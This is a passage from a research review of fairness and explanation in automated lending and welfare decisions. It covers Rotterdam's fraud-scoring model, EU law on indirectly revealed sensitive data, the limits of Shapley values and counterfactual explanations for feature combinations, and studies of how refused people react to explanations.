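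Neither single parenthood nor number of children is a protected characteristic in Britain's Equality Act or a special category of data under the GDPR. A lender that refused single parents might still be liable for indirect sex discrimination, since most single parents are women. Kim and colleagues call both attributes "sensitive", meaning that they can lead to unfair treatment.

They defend their small subgroups by pointing out that most contain more than 1,000 people, while the commonly used German Credit data have only 1,000 in total. That is a weak standard, because when the newer paper *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* divided the German data into about 32 subgroups, it had only 16 training examples for each. The Spanish data are much better suited to studying combinations of features.

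### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used software to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The city ranked recipients by a risk score between 0 and 1 and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores each year. Some only had to show bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to check how many people lived there.

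In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained and tested the model. The model took 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, number of children, roommates, length of the current or last relationship and days spent in financial difficulty. About 20 inputs concerned language. Others recorded caseworkers' opinions, including remarks on people's appearance.

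The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which applied up to nine tests in sequence. The result of one test determined which test came next, so a tree could, for example, count roommates against people in one district but not in another. Such a model can therefore learn interactions without anyone programming them in.

To isolate the effect of a feature, Braun and colleagues copied the city's data and changed that feature for everyone. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. They then counted how many people in each copy scored above the threshold for the riskiest 10%. They also changed several features at once to build profiles based on people they had interviewed.

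| Profile | Compared with | How much likelier the model was to flag the first |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Man | 1.25 times |
| Poor Dutch | Good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mother with money problems | Man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother | Single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

In the riskiest version of the struggling mother profile, the woman's current or last relationship had lasted two years and she had been in financial difficulty for 500 days. Another profile was an Arabic-speaking man with poor Dutch who lived with three roommates in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70% of residents have a migrant background. When Braun and colleagues gave everyone in the data this man's characteristics, more than 16% scored above the threshold.

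These results show that disadvantages accumulated, but not that they compounded. Braun and colleagues published all four averages for only one pair, and there the combined effect was slightly smaller than the sum of its parts. Being a woman added an average of 0.022 to the risk score of someone without children and 0.018 to that of a parent. For the migrant mother they compared only the two extremes, and a test would also need a migrant father and a Dutch mother, among others. Multiplying the gaps for poor Dutch language skills and for a struggling mother already predicts a gap of about six times, though the profiles don't match exactly, so a gap of just over five times can be explained without an extra penalty for the combination. The distinction makes little difference to the person under investigation, because several small additions can push a score over the threshold when none of them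 would alone, as happened to the refused applicant in Finland.

Language was the strongest proxy for ethnicity that Braun and colleagues found. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, has said that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Deleting the 20 language inputs would not have removed the information about language. Caseworkers often judged that people who had not passed the Dutch requirement were unlikely to find a job soon, and they were less likely to write comments about these people's attitude. An empty comment box was therefore a possible sign of poor Dutch, and it raised the migrant man's score slightly.

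The investigation could not show whether the model was wrong about these groups, because the city withheld the records of who had committed fraud. There are other reasons to distrust the model. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. About half of the people in the training data had a fraud label, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Age was the most influential input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

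Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. Government-backed auditors had found that some of its data could lead to biased results and that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city told Braun and colleagues that it had changed the inputs four times before giving up, and that it now considered the language variables an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city had also written code to check the model for bias but never used it. When the investigation came out in 2023, the city was working on a replacement. Lighthouse Reports later examined a similar model in Amsterdam, which spent years trying to make it unbiased and then dropped it after a trial.

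The Rotterdam case is good evidence that a system can act on combinations of ordinary facts. It doesn't show how people feel when someone tells them this has happened, because most of the people flagged never learned why.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued parents for childcare benefit fraud for years before the scandal broke in 2019. Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, put the number of families at 26,000 and note that people with dual nationality were hit especially hard. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million after finding that officials had unlawfully kept records of dual nationality and that a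 model for selecting risky applications had used nationality in a discriminatory way.

The model is a poor example of harmless features becoming sensitive together, because nationality is an obvious stand-in for origin. The repayment rules are a better example of linked circumstances. Officials often demanded the whole benefit back over a small error, and poorer parents, who received more benefit, owed more and had less to pay it with. Vethman and colleagues say that such bias compounds older discrimination against groups such as Black single mothers of Surinamese descent. They base this on the history of Dutch welfare, not on measurements of the model.

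### When EU law protects what data reveal

Lithuania used to require the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. The head of one such body refused to file a declaration, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the EU as case C-184/20.

Two partners' names are not sensitive separately, but together they usually show whether the couple is of the same sex. In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that publishing data that indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data, which the GDPR generally prohibits. The GDPR covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The court declined to read "concerning" as requiring a more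 direct link, because that would have weakened the protection.

The court also said that publishing several pieces of personal data can make the intrusion more serious, because together they give a "particularly detailed picture" of someone's private life. This is close to Singh and colleagues' claim about compounding, but it is about sensitivity in the privacy sense, and the judgment is not evidence that a man would be hurt to read his partner's name in a letter from his bank.

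Later rulings extended the principle. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the court applied it to records of visits to websites and apps that relate to a special category, such as a dating app for gay people. In 2024 it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even when no prescription is needed. The GDPR largely bars fully automated decisions based on special category data without explicit consent, so a lender that scores bank statements may face legal risk. Payments to a hospital, a church or a trade union can reveal special category data, and the court has not said how indirect the link can be and still count. American lending law is more permissive. Its official commentary says a lender may ask for credit information even if it indirectly discloses marital status.

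In November 2025 the EU nearly reversed the 2022 ruling. A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's plan to simplify EU data law, limited special protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive characteristic. Under that draft, the courier company could have stored its guess about the employee's health without special protection. The Commission dropped the change before publishing the proposal, according to Mondaq, but added new grounds on which companies may use special category data. *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reported that Anu Talus, who chairs the body of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved".

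The published proposal would also count data as personal only if the company holding them could realistically identify the person. A company with dates of birth and postcodes but no voter list might then fall outside the GDPR. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

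## What does an explanation show when a combination decided the case?

However the law classifies the data, a refused applicant learns only what the lender's explanation includes. Ferrara notes that calculating Shapley values, a form of feature attribution, is one of the most popular ways to produce explanations. Shapley values can't show whether the effects of two features compounded or added up.

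### How Shapley values divide the blame

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to build SHAP, a tool for explaining the predictions of any model. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score.

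Start with the reference applicant and change the features one at a time to the real applicant's values, noting how far the score moves at each step. A feature may matter more or less depending on which others have already changed, so repeat this in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average movement it causes:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S is any set of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The second bracket is the change in score from adding feature i to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the sum runs over every possible S.

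Shapley values are the only attributions with all four of these properties. They add up to the whole gap between the model's output and the baseline, features with equal effects get equal shares, a feature that changes nothing gets zero, and a feature's value for the sum of two models is the sum of its values for each model.

Now take an applicant who is a single parent and works part-time. The reference applicant has a partner and a full-time job, is otherwise identical, and scores 60 points. Two lenders use different models, with these invented scores:

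| Applicant | Additive model | Combination model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 60 | 60 |
| Single parent only | 55 | 60 |
| Part-time only | 55 | 60 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

In the additive model, each feature lowers the score by 5 points in either order, so the Shapley values are −5 and −5. In the combination model, changing single parenthood first leaves the score at 60, and changing part-time work then lowers it by 10. In the other order, part-time work has no effect and single parenthood lowers the score by 10. Each feature averages (0 − 10) / 2 = −5, so the two lenders would send the same explanation.

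This can happen whatever the numbers are. Shapley values add up to the whole gap, so anyone can write an additive model that gives each feature an effect equal to its Shapley value, and the two models will then have the same explanation for that applicant. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP* (2022) likewise notes that in medical predictions a feature's SHAP value sums its own effect and its interactions, so a doctor can't tell which of them drove the result.

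SHAP usually compares the applicant with the average of a population instead of with one person, but its values still don't show whether a combination decided the case. If 10% of applicants are single parents and 10% work part-time, independently of each other, SHAP assigns each feature −4.5 for the additive model and −4.95 for the combination model. But an additive model that deducted 5.5 points for each feature would also give −4.95.

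The choice of reference matters more in practice. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), at the bank Wells Fargo, developed a method for this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The method compares the refused applicant with one whom the bank would accept. This reference applicant might have median values, near-maximum values, or the refused applicant's own values with the smallest changes needed for approval. If the reference applicant also works part-time, the explanation of the combination model attributes all 10 points to single parenthood and none to part-time work. If the reference applicant works full-time, it divides the points equally between the two.

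Nair and colleagues find it natural to split an interaction equally between the two features involved, and some evidence suggests that other people do too. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, told 34 online participants that a cough and a fever together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and showed them a model in which only the pair mattered. Asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, most participants split them equally, but the task didn't invite them to assign points to the combination.

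### What separates the two models

Lundberg and colleagues also provide a way to show interactions. For two features, the Shapley interaction value is the interaction contrast between the four scores. The additive model gives 50 − 55 − 55 + 60 = 0, and the combination model gives 50 − 60 − 60 + 60 = −10. When there are other features, the method calculates this contrast for each possible set of them switched to the applicant's values, then takes a weighted average.

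The software displays the result as a grid, which is easy to misread. It splits each interaction between two cells, so the −10 appears as −5 and −5. The cell for each feature's own effect contains the rest of its Shapley value, which is zero here. A loan officer who looked at only one of the interaction cells would think the combination had half its actual effect.

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), who present *shapiq*, a software package for calculating interactions, call a positive value "synergy" and a negative one "redundancy". Their example of synergy is latitude and longitude, which give an exact location only together. But the sign depends on what the model outputs. The combination model's −10 would count as redundancy if the model outputs credit points, but the same effect would be positive, and count as synergy, if it outputs risk.

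Pairwise interactions can also misrepresent larger combinations. Suppose the applicant loses the 10 points only when three things are true together: being a single parent, working part-time and being behind with the rent. Each of the three pairs then gets an interaction of −5, although no pair lowers the score without the third feature. To make the total come to −10, the grid gives each feature an effect of its own of about +1.7, as if being behind with the rent improved the score. An explanation that included three-way interactions could assign all 10 points to the three features together.

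Calculating the effects of feature combinations exactly, with no shortcuts, requires the model's score for every possible set of features. Muschalik and colleagues put this at 65,536 evaluations for 16 features, and each additional feature doubles the number. Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 inputs, so it would require about 7 × 10⁹⁴ evaluations.

Two shortcuts make the computation manageable for many lenders. If a model contains no interactions beyond pairs, Nair and colleagues' method needs only four evaluations per pair, or 180 for ten features. If the model also contains three-way interactions, the method needs eight evaluations per trio, or 960. The second shortcut, Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm for models made of decision trees, explains a prediction from 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Calculating interactions requires running it twice per feature, which at that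 speed would take about 16 seconds per applicant.

Rotterdam's model was made of trees, so the city could have calculated its pairwise interactions. Reading them would have been harder, since 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs. An auditor has to choose which pairs to look at, and protected attributes are an obvious place to start. *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022) did this with data on law students. In the original model, gender interacted strongly with age, and race with full-time status. Training the model to reduce bias removed both patterns, but interactions between other attributes grew stronger.

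### Counterfactuals over two features

Some researchers think explanations should describe the decision rather than the score behind it. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example in which one feature has the largest Shapley value, 10 against 6 for each of the other two, but can never change the outcome. The other two features put the score past the threshold on their own, and without them the first feature contributes nothing.

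They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that meets two conditions. Changing the whole set reverses the decision, and changing only part of it doesn't. For the single parent who works part-time, the result depends on the pass mark as well as the model:

| Pass mark | Additive model | Combination model |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Changing either feature is enough | Changing either feature is enough |
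| 58 | Both features must change | Changing either feature is enough |

Counterfactuals can therefore distinguish the two models at a pass mark of 58, but Shapley values can't, even when they are calculated for the decision itself. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that both features can get a weight of 0.5 whether a system requires both to change or only one. An interaction value for the decision would distinguish these cases. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, this value is −1 when either change is enough and +1 when both are necessary.

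At a pass mark of 55, the counterfactuals are identical for both models. They describe the decisions accurately, because with either model the lender refuses only people with both features. But an applicant needs the four scores to find out whether the lender's model has a special penalty for single parents who work part-time.

A lender will often give only one counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed this kind of explanation as a response to the GDPR. It centres on the "closest possible world", the smallest change that would have brought a better outcome. In its example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. The lender could tell our applicant, "If you had worked full-time, we would have approved your loan." This is true under the combination model. But it doesn't mention single parenthood, even though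 the lender would also have approved a part-time worker with a partner.

The smallest counterfactual therefore includes both features in the wrong cases. It includes both when either alone would have led to refusal, but only one when the refusal depended on having both. The Finnish applicant, for example, could have received a truthful letter that mentioned only his language, and he would not have learned from it that his gender also counted.

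Which feature the lender names depends on how it measures the size of a change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features rarely share a common scale, so someone has to decide whether a change in working hours is bigger than a change in family circumstances. Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the designer set a penalty for changing each feature. In their example of a heart attack warning, an infinite penalty on changing gender makes the system suggest new daily habits instead. This gives the patient useful advice, but a lender that followed the same rule would never tell an applicant that a fixed characteristic had contributed to a refusal.

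The advice to work full-time may not be useful, because the applicant's lack of a partner, which the letter doesn't mention, may prevent them from working full-time. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* acknowledges that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful and suggests offering several. Listing every minimal set of changes that would have reversed the refusal would solve most of the problem here. An applicant who reads that either a partner or a full-time job would have been enough can work out that the refusal depended on both features.

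### Are explanations equally good for everyone?

The explanations so far have been accurate calculations for one applicant, but many methods only approximate the model, and the approximation may be worse for some groups than for others. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared six explanation methods on three datasets, checking whether explanations matched the model, stayed the same under small changes, agreed with each other and were short. Gaps in explanation quality between groups were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear, and with certain methods, including SHAP.

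*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) used simulated data to study why explanations match a neural network more faithfully for some groups than for others. Giving one group a smaller sample opened gaps of at most 1.6%. The gaps reached 27.63% under "concept shift", where the same features predict different outcomes in different groups. Concept shift is an interaction between group membership and the other features, as when part-time work predicts default only among single parents. The simulations therefore suggest that explanations may be least accurate when features compound, though the study did not test particular combinations of features.

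Popoola and Sheppard wanted a measure that covers combinations of protected attributes. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, short for Multi-category Explanation Stability Disparity, compare how stable explanations are across subgroups. The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide people into subgroups by every combination of the protected attributes.
2. Explain each person's prediction with both SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around that person, and combine the two sets of attributions.
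3. Make several slightly altered copies of the person's data by adding random noise and replacing some features with a standard value, then explain each copy. The person's stability is the average of 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between the original attributions and a copy's. A value of 1 means the explanation never changes.
4. Average the stability in each subgroup, separately for people with each actual outcome, and pull the averages of small subgroups towards everyone's average. A subgroup of n people keeps a share n / (n + λ) of its own figure, where λ is chosen by the analyst. The two averages are then combined, weighted by how common each outcome is.
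5. Compare every pair of subgroups and average the gaps, giving the most weight to pairs that include a subgroup with very unstable explanations.

They tested it on three standard datasets with small neural networks. German Credit has four subgroups by age and sex, a recidivism dataset has four by race and gender, and Adult Income has eight by age, race and sex. They also built a method that searches for a model that does well on accuracy, equal outcomes and MESD at once. These are three of the five training methods they compared, and lower scores are better:

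| Training method | Adult Income | Recidivism | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0012 | 0.0156 | 0.0006 |
| Training constrained to fair outcomes | 0.0043 | 0.0163 | 0.0015 |
| Popoola and Sheppard's method | 0.0006 | 0.0034 | 0.0004 |

On Adult Income, the constraints cut the largest gap in favourable predictions from 0.305 to 0.064, but the constrained models had the least stable explanations for some subgroups. More equal outcomes evidently do not guarantee equally stable explanations. The constraints also made those models much less accurate, so the fairness target may not be what made the explanations less stable.

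The scores are tiny. Stability runs from 0 to 1, so a weighted gap of 0.0006 on German Credit means the explanations were almost equally stable across all subgroups. The recidivism scores are larger but erratic. Under ordinary training, the mean over five runs was 0.0156 with a standard deviation of 0.0293, which is possible only if one run accounted for at least three-quarters of the total. Raising the noise in the altered copies from the lowest to the highest setting increased the score on Adult Income from 0.001 to 0.006, a larger change than any difference between training methods on that dataset. The search algorithm, as printed, also compares candidate models on the test data, which would make the method's results look better than they are.

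Under ordinary training, stability for the four recidivism subgroups was 0.73, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.88. The lowest figure was for the smallest subgroup, apparently white women. Adding the separate effects of race and gender predicts 0.85 for them, so the extra instability was specific to the combination. But a weighted average of these gaps should be about 0.13, more than eight times the reported score, so the subgroup figures may come from one unusual run.

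The weighting also has a flaw. A pair's weight is the amount by which its risk exceeds a threshold. Every pair that includes the worst subgroup has the same risk, so with four subgroups, three of the six pairs tie for the highest. If the threshold is meant to pick out the worst third of pairs, it equals that highest risk, so every weight is zero and the score is zero however large the gap. The published scores aren't zero, so the experiments must have used a lower threshold or a slightly different calculation.

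Pulling small subgroups towards the average shrinks real gaps as well as those caused by small samples, a drawback it shares with Foulds and colleagues' smoothing. Before this adjustment, the smallest recidivism subgroup had a stability of 0.65, against 0.72 to 0.75 for the others. Popoola and Sheppard attribute this gap to the small sample.

The larger limitation is that stable explanations can be wrong or unfair. Popoola and Sheppard introduce MESD with the example of a white man and a Black woman whose loans are both approved, the man's because of his income and credit history and the woman's because of her postcode and debts. If both explanations stay the same when the data change slightly, MESD shows no difference between them. Popoola and Sheppard chose to measure stability because people with different finances should get different explanations, and they accept that a model with stable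 explanations may still reason inconsistently. An auditor can use MESD to identify subgroups whose explanations are unreliable, but not to establish that the reasons are fair.

### Can an explanation certify a fair process?

A second paper by the same authors sets a more demanding standard. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, require that

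P(E | x, A = a) = P(E | x, A = b).

Among people with the same relevant features x, the mix of explanations E should be the same for any two values a and b of the protected attribute A, which can also be a combination of attributes such as race and sex. If men and women with the same income and debts apply for loans, the lender shouldn't cite debts to the women more often than to the men.

The definition depends heavily on which features count as relevant. Popoola and Sheppard exclude the protected attribute and its proxies, but few features are pure proxies. If part-time work counts as relevant, the definition never compares part-time workers with full-time ones. If it counts as a proxy, the definition forbids explanations that differ because of it. The definition also measures only whether explanations are the same, so a lender that told everyone "You did not meet our criteria" would satisfy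 it.

After-the-fact explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME learn about a model only by sending it inputs and observing its outputs. Popoola and Sheppard argue that this makes them "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's process is fair, and that better algorithms won't help. If a lender's system behaves fairly on the inputs an auditor sends and unfairly on real applicants, the auditor's explanations will look the same as those for a fair model. Researchers have built systems like this to show that a lender could hide discrimination deliberately.

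The argument is partly right, because an auditor who can only send queries to a lender's server can't be sure that the same model answers real applicants. But it doesn't fully support the formal statement that a fair and an unfair model can receive identical explanations. Fairness is defined there by the rule above, which depends only on explanations, so if every applicant got the same explanation under both models, both would pass or both would fail. The argument works if the auditor explains different cases from the ones the lender decides, or if "unfair" refers to hidden reasoning that the definition doesn't mention.

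Some of their summaries also overstate the evidence they cite. They first say that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that no method of a certain kind can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones, but later describe the same work as "specific attack constructions rather than a universal impossibility theorem". Examples of successful deception don't prove that every auditor can be fooled.

Popoola and Sheppard also make an argument from causation. Each applicant has only one sex and one ethnicity, so nobody can observe what explanation the same person would have received with a different sex or ethnicity. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, writing earlier about a different question, supply a reply. The causes of a computer's decision are easier to find than causes in nature, because the investigator can change the input and run the program again. This shows what the program does with an entry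 for sex, but not what the applicant's salary would have been without discrimination.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) takes a similar view to the survey and argues that instability is unavoidable because these methods replace a complex model with a simpler one. It adds that the explanations have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the decision, so a refused applicant can't use them to meaningfully challenge it. This criticism applies to LIME, which fits a simpler model, but it is too strong for counterfactuals and for exact Shapley values, which are computed from the lender's own model. A counterfactual such as "With a full-time job you would have been approved" is a claim about the lender's model that anyone with access to it can check.

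Some evidence also suggests that attributions can reveal bias when nobody is hiding it. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) examined a model of recidivism scores and found an average absolute SHAP value for race of 0.05, compared with 0.01 when race was assigned at random. But a value of zero doesn't prove that a model is fair. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the protected attribute is the square of another feature, and the model uses only that other feature. Predictions still differ with the protected attribute, even though it has no direct effect on them.

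How much an explanation can prove therefore depends on access to the model and to records of its use. The journalists who investigated Rotterdam's welfare model could run it themselves. A regulator who could do the same with a lender's model, and had records showing that the lender used it, could establish much of what Popoola and Sheppard say is impossible, while an applicant with a single letter could establish very little of it.

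Popoola and Sheppard also ask that people in every group be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it. Access to the model cannot provide this, and they say that no existing metric measures it. The last step of their proposed audit is to ask people from the affected groups whether they can identify the main reason for a decision, know how to contest it and think it was fair.

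## Do people find an explanation more hurtful when it combines sensitive features?

Nobody appears to have tested this. There are many studies of how people react to explanations of automated decisions, but no published experiment seems to have given people who were refused explanations that mention two sensitive features, separately and together, and measured how they felt. In most studies, participants judge decisions about somebody else, and researchers measure perceived fairness, blame or trust. Explanations in these studies that name a sensitive feature usually name only one.

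### Reactions to other people's refusals

The complaint that advice to earn more is "condescending" came from people playing loan officers. Singh and colleagues recruited 70 people for their study of directive explanations through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 54 who seemed to take the work seriously. Each participant saw nine loan refusals and six approvals, and ranked three explanations of each decision for the customer. A non-directive explanation gave only a counterfactual, such as an income above $42,000. A specific directive added one action, such as paying off a car loan, and a generic directive added a kind of action, such as reducing debt. Of the 810 rankings, 49% put the specific directive first, 26% the generic directive and 25% the non-directive explanation.

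Participants were unusually likely to prefer the non-directive explanation in the case of Evan, whom the lender refused because he earned only $30,000. The directives suggested ways to earn more, but one participant pointed out that Evan "may not be able to increase his income".

This shows what people would hesitate to tell Evan, which may differ from what would hurt him. It does not show how people react to combinations of sensitive features, because Evan was refused on income alone. Singh and colleagues drew the cases at random from real loan records and did not deliberately vary how sensitive the features were. They also did not ask participants about their income. They cite figures suggesting that about two-thirds of Mechanical Turk workers earn less than $40,000, so many of the participants playing loan officers may have had incomes like Evan's. It would have been useful to know whether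 they found the advice more insulting than better-paid participants did.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested explanations that mention race. They showed each of 160 American online workers six criminal defendants, with a model's prediction of whether each defendant would reoffend, and asked them to rate the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7. Some explanations said that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. These explanations lowered the ratings among participants who thought it unfair to use race at all, but not among the third who thought it fair or were neutral. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.05).

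Dodge and colleagues varied the influence of only one sensitive feature, race. Some explanations listed every feature with its weight, so they mentioned race and age together, and a few participants objected to both. No version left out just one of the two, so the study can't separate the objections. Participants' own race made no significant difference, but only about 34 of them were not white, and the study divided them among eight versions, so it could easily have missed a difference.

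In the first study in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 209 Americans read about Taylor, whom an AI system rejected for a programming job. The system either gave no reason, said that Taylor lacked experience, or said that Taylor was a woman. People who read the last version thought the decision much less fair and put more blame on the developer and the company, but not on the system itself.

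Their second study, with 406 people, varied both the explanation and the outcome. Taylor went to hospital with symptoms of a heart attack, and the system gave her low priority, with one of the same three kinds of explanation. In half the versions she later saw a doctor, and in the other half she died waiting. Both the discriminatory explanation and the death increased blame, and the two effects did not interact significantly. If Taylor's death is a rough stand-in for high stakes, the effects of stakes and sensitivity look additive. This evidence is weak, though, because each version had only about 68 readers, too few to detect anything but a large interaction. A third study, with 538 people, found a few interactions, but they were tiny.

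In the third study, Taylor was either a woman or African American, and the discriminatory explanation cited that feature. Lima and colleagues never made Taylor a Black woman, so the study did not test the two sensitive features together.

Sometimes readers don't realise that a feature is sensitive. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay, with help from a model deliberately biased against women. Each profile showed the applicant's gender or university, but never both. Some universities were women's colleges, so the university was a proxy for gender. Explanations helped participants notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. Participants noticed the bias based on university once Goyal and colleagues told them that the model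 was biased and which universities were associated with women.

An applicant who went to a women's college would probably need less help than an uninvolved reader to notice a sensitive combination in an explanation. Similarly, a stranger may see nothing painful in a letter that mentions a new surname and no joint account, while a recently divorced woman may see at once that the two details together reveal her divorce. Reactions from uninvolved readers could therefore seriously understate how much a combination hurts.

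### Fair explanations can still hurt

Most of these studies measure whether a decision seems fair, which is a poor measure of how much it hurts. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (Olckers, Vidler and Walsh, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which rejected applicants learned how their test scores compared with those of successful applicants. The information made the process seem fairer but damaged the applicants' view of themselves. A lender that chose between rejection letters by their fairness ratings could therefore choose the more hurtful one.

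Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, had planned to ask whether the decision-maker treated the person with dignity and respect, using questions from research on workplace justice that come closer to measuring hurt. They dropped these questions because participants in early trials found them hard to interpret when the decision-maker was a computer and the case was imaginary. They kept questions about whether people understood the decision, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

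"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage" reports interviews with 19 people in a laboratory and online surveys of two groups, one of 325 and one of 65. Participants read about people whom an algorithm had treated badly, for example by refusing them a loan or a promotion or by charging them more for car insurance. Each explanation took one of four styles: the weight of each factor, the changes that would have led to a different result, a similar past customer, or statistics for groups such as women. Every version of a case used the same facts about the person, so the study varied the style of explanation and not the features. Several people in the laboratory found the statistics demeaning, and the title quotes one of them.

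Online, the style of explanation affected ratings mainly when people saw more than one style. Each person in the larger group saw only one, and ratings were much the same whichever style it was. Each person in the smaller group saw all four styles applied to the same case, and this group rated the comparison with a past customer as less fair. Someone who applies to a single lender gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so an experiment that shows every reader several letters may find differences that real applicants would never feel.

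Olckers and colleagues emailed nearly 13,000 users of an Australian jobs website, and 141 completed their survey. Of the 74 who described how they felt when an employer gave no explanation, 60 reported negative feelings. One wrote "Crushed. Doubted my competence and value". So a refusal hurt most of these respondents even without an explanation. With a response rate of about 1%, the survey probably attracted people with grievances, so the share of negative answers may be too high.

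Thirteen respondents said they wanted the truth, honesty or the real reason. One asked employers not to write "overqualified" when the problem was age, so that applicant would rather hear about a protected attribute than receive a euphemism. The survey did not vary the reasons people received.

A more recent interview study, *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), found that quick automated rejections left people feeling dehumanised. Participants felt that the software had reduced them to keywords and missed what they were good at. The study says that the speed of the rejections "compound[s]" the emotional toll of looking for work, but only in the sense of making it worse. The study interviewed people directly affected by automated hiring, which is rare in this literature, but it can't separate the effect of disability from that of speed or silence.

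Some researchers measure emotion, but for other purposes. *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* describes a finding that explanations worsened people's mood when the task was easy, while advice on a difficult task improved it. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025) cites a study in which wrong advice caused negative feelings and correct advice positive ones. In both cases people were reacting to how helpful the machine was, and the explanations told them nothing unwelcome about themselves.

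The newest studies do not fill this gap either. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) had 1,919 American job seekers choose eight times between two hiring systems. The systems differed in features such as error rate, the option to appeal and explanation. This measures how much people value having an explanation, not how they react to its description of them. Daish (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to decide parole cases. Their decisions were less biased by both sex and ethnicity when they saw charts of possible ethnic bias in the AI's advice than when they decided unaided. That is encouraging, but the participants were again deciding about other people.

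*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines refusal letters written by language models. One tells an applicant that a 48-month loan is far longer than the average of about 18 months for approved applicants, and suggests asking for a shorter one. The study checks whether each letter is accurate and whether it mentions protected attributes, and scores how positive the wording is. This letter scored 0.20, slightly positive. The score describes only the text, and a warmly worded letter can still humiliate its reader.

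### A survey about combined data

One older study asked people about combinations, though it was about privacy. Bilogrevic and Ortlieb (2016), in *If You Put All The Pieces Together*, surveyed 918 American internet users and then interviewed 14 people. Survey participants ranked ten types of data by how well each could identify someone. A week of GPS positions came first or second in 74% of the rankings, an email address in 60% and a postcode in 21%. Participants then rated four combinations of three types, from 1 for "not at all identifying" to 5 for "extremely identifying".

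The combination of email address, purchases and browsing history got the highest average rating, above the combination of GPS positions, interests and marital status, although people ranked GPS positions as the most identifying single type of data. Bilogrevic and Ortlieb concluded that people see a combination of "not-so-identifying" data as more identifying than the single most identifying type.

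The results do not quite show compounding. Nobody rated GPS positions alone on the scale from 1 to 5, so there is no score to compare with the combinations. One set of three data types scored higher than another set of three, but the higher-scoring set also included an email address, the second most identifying type. A test of compounding would have needed ratings for each type alone and for each set, all on the same scale.

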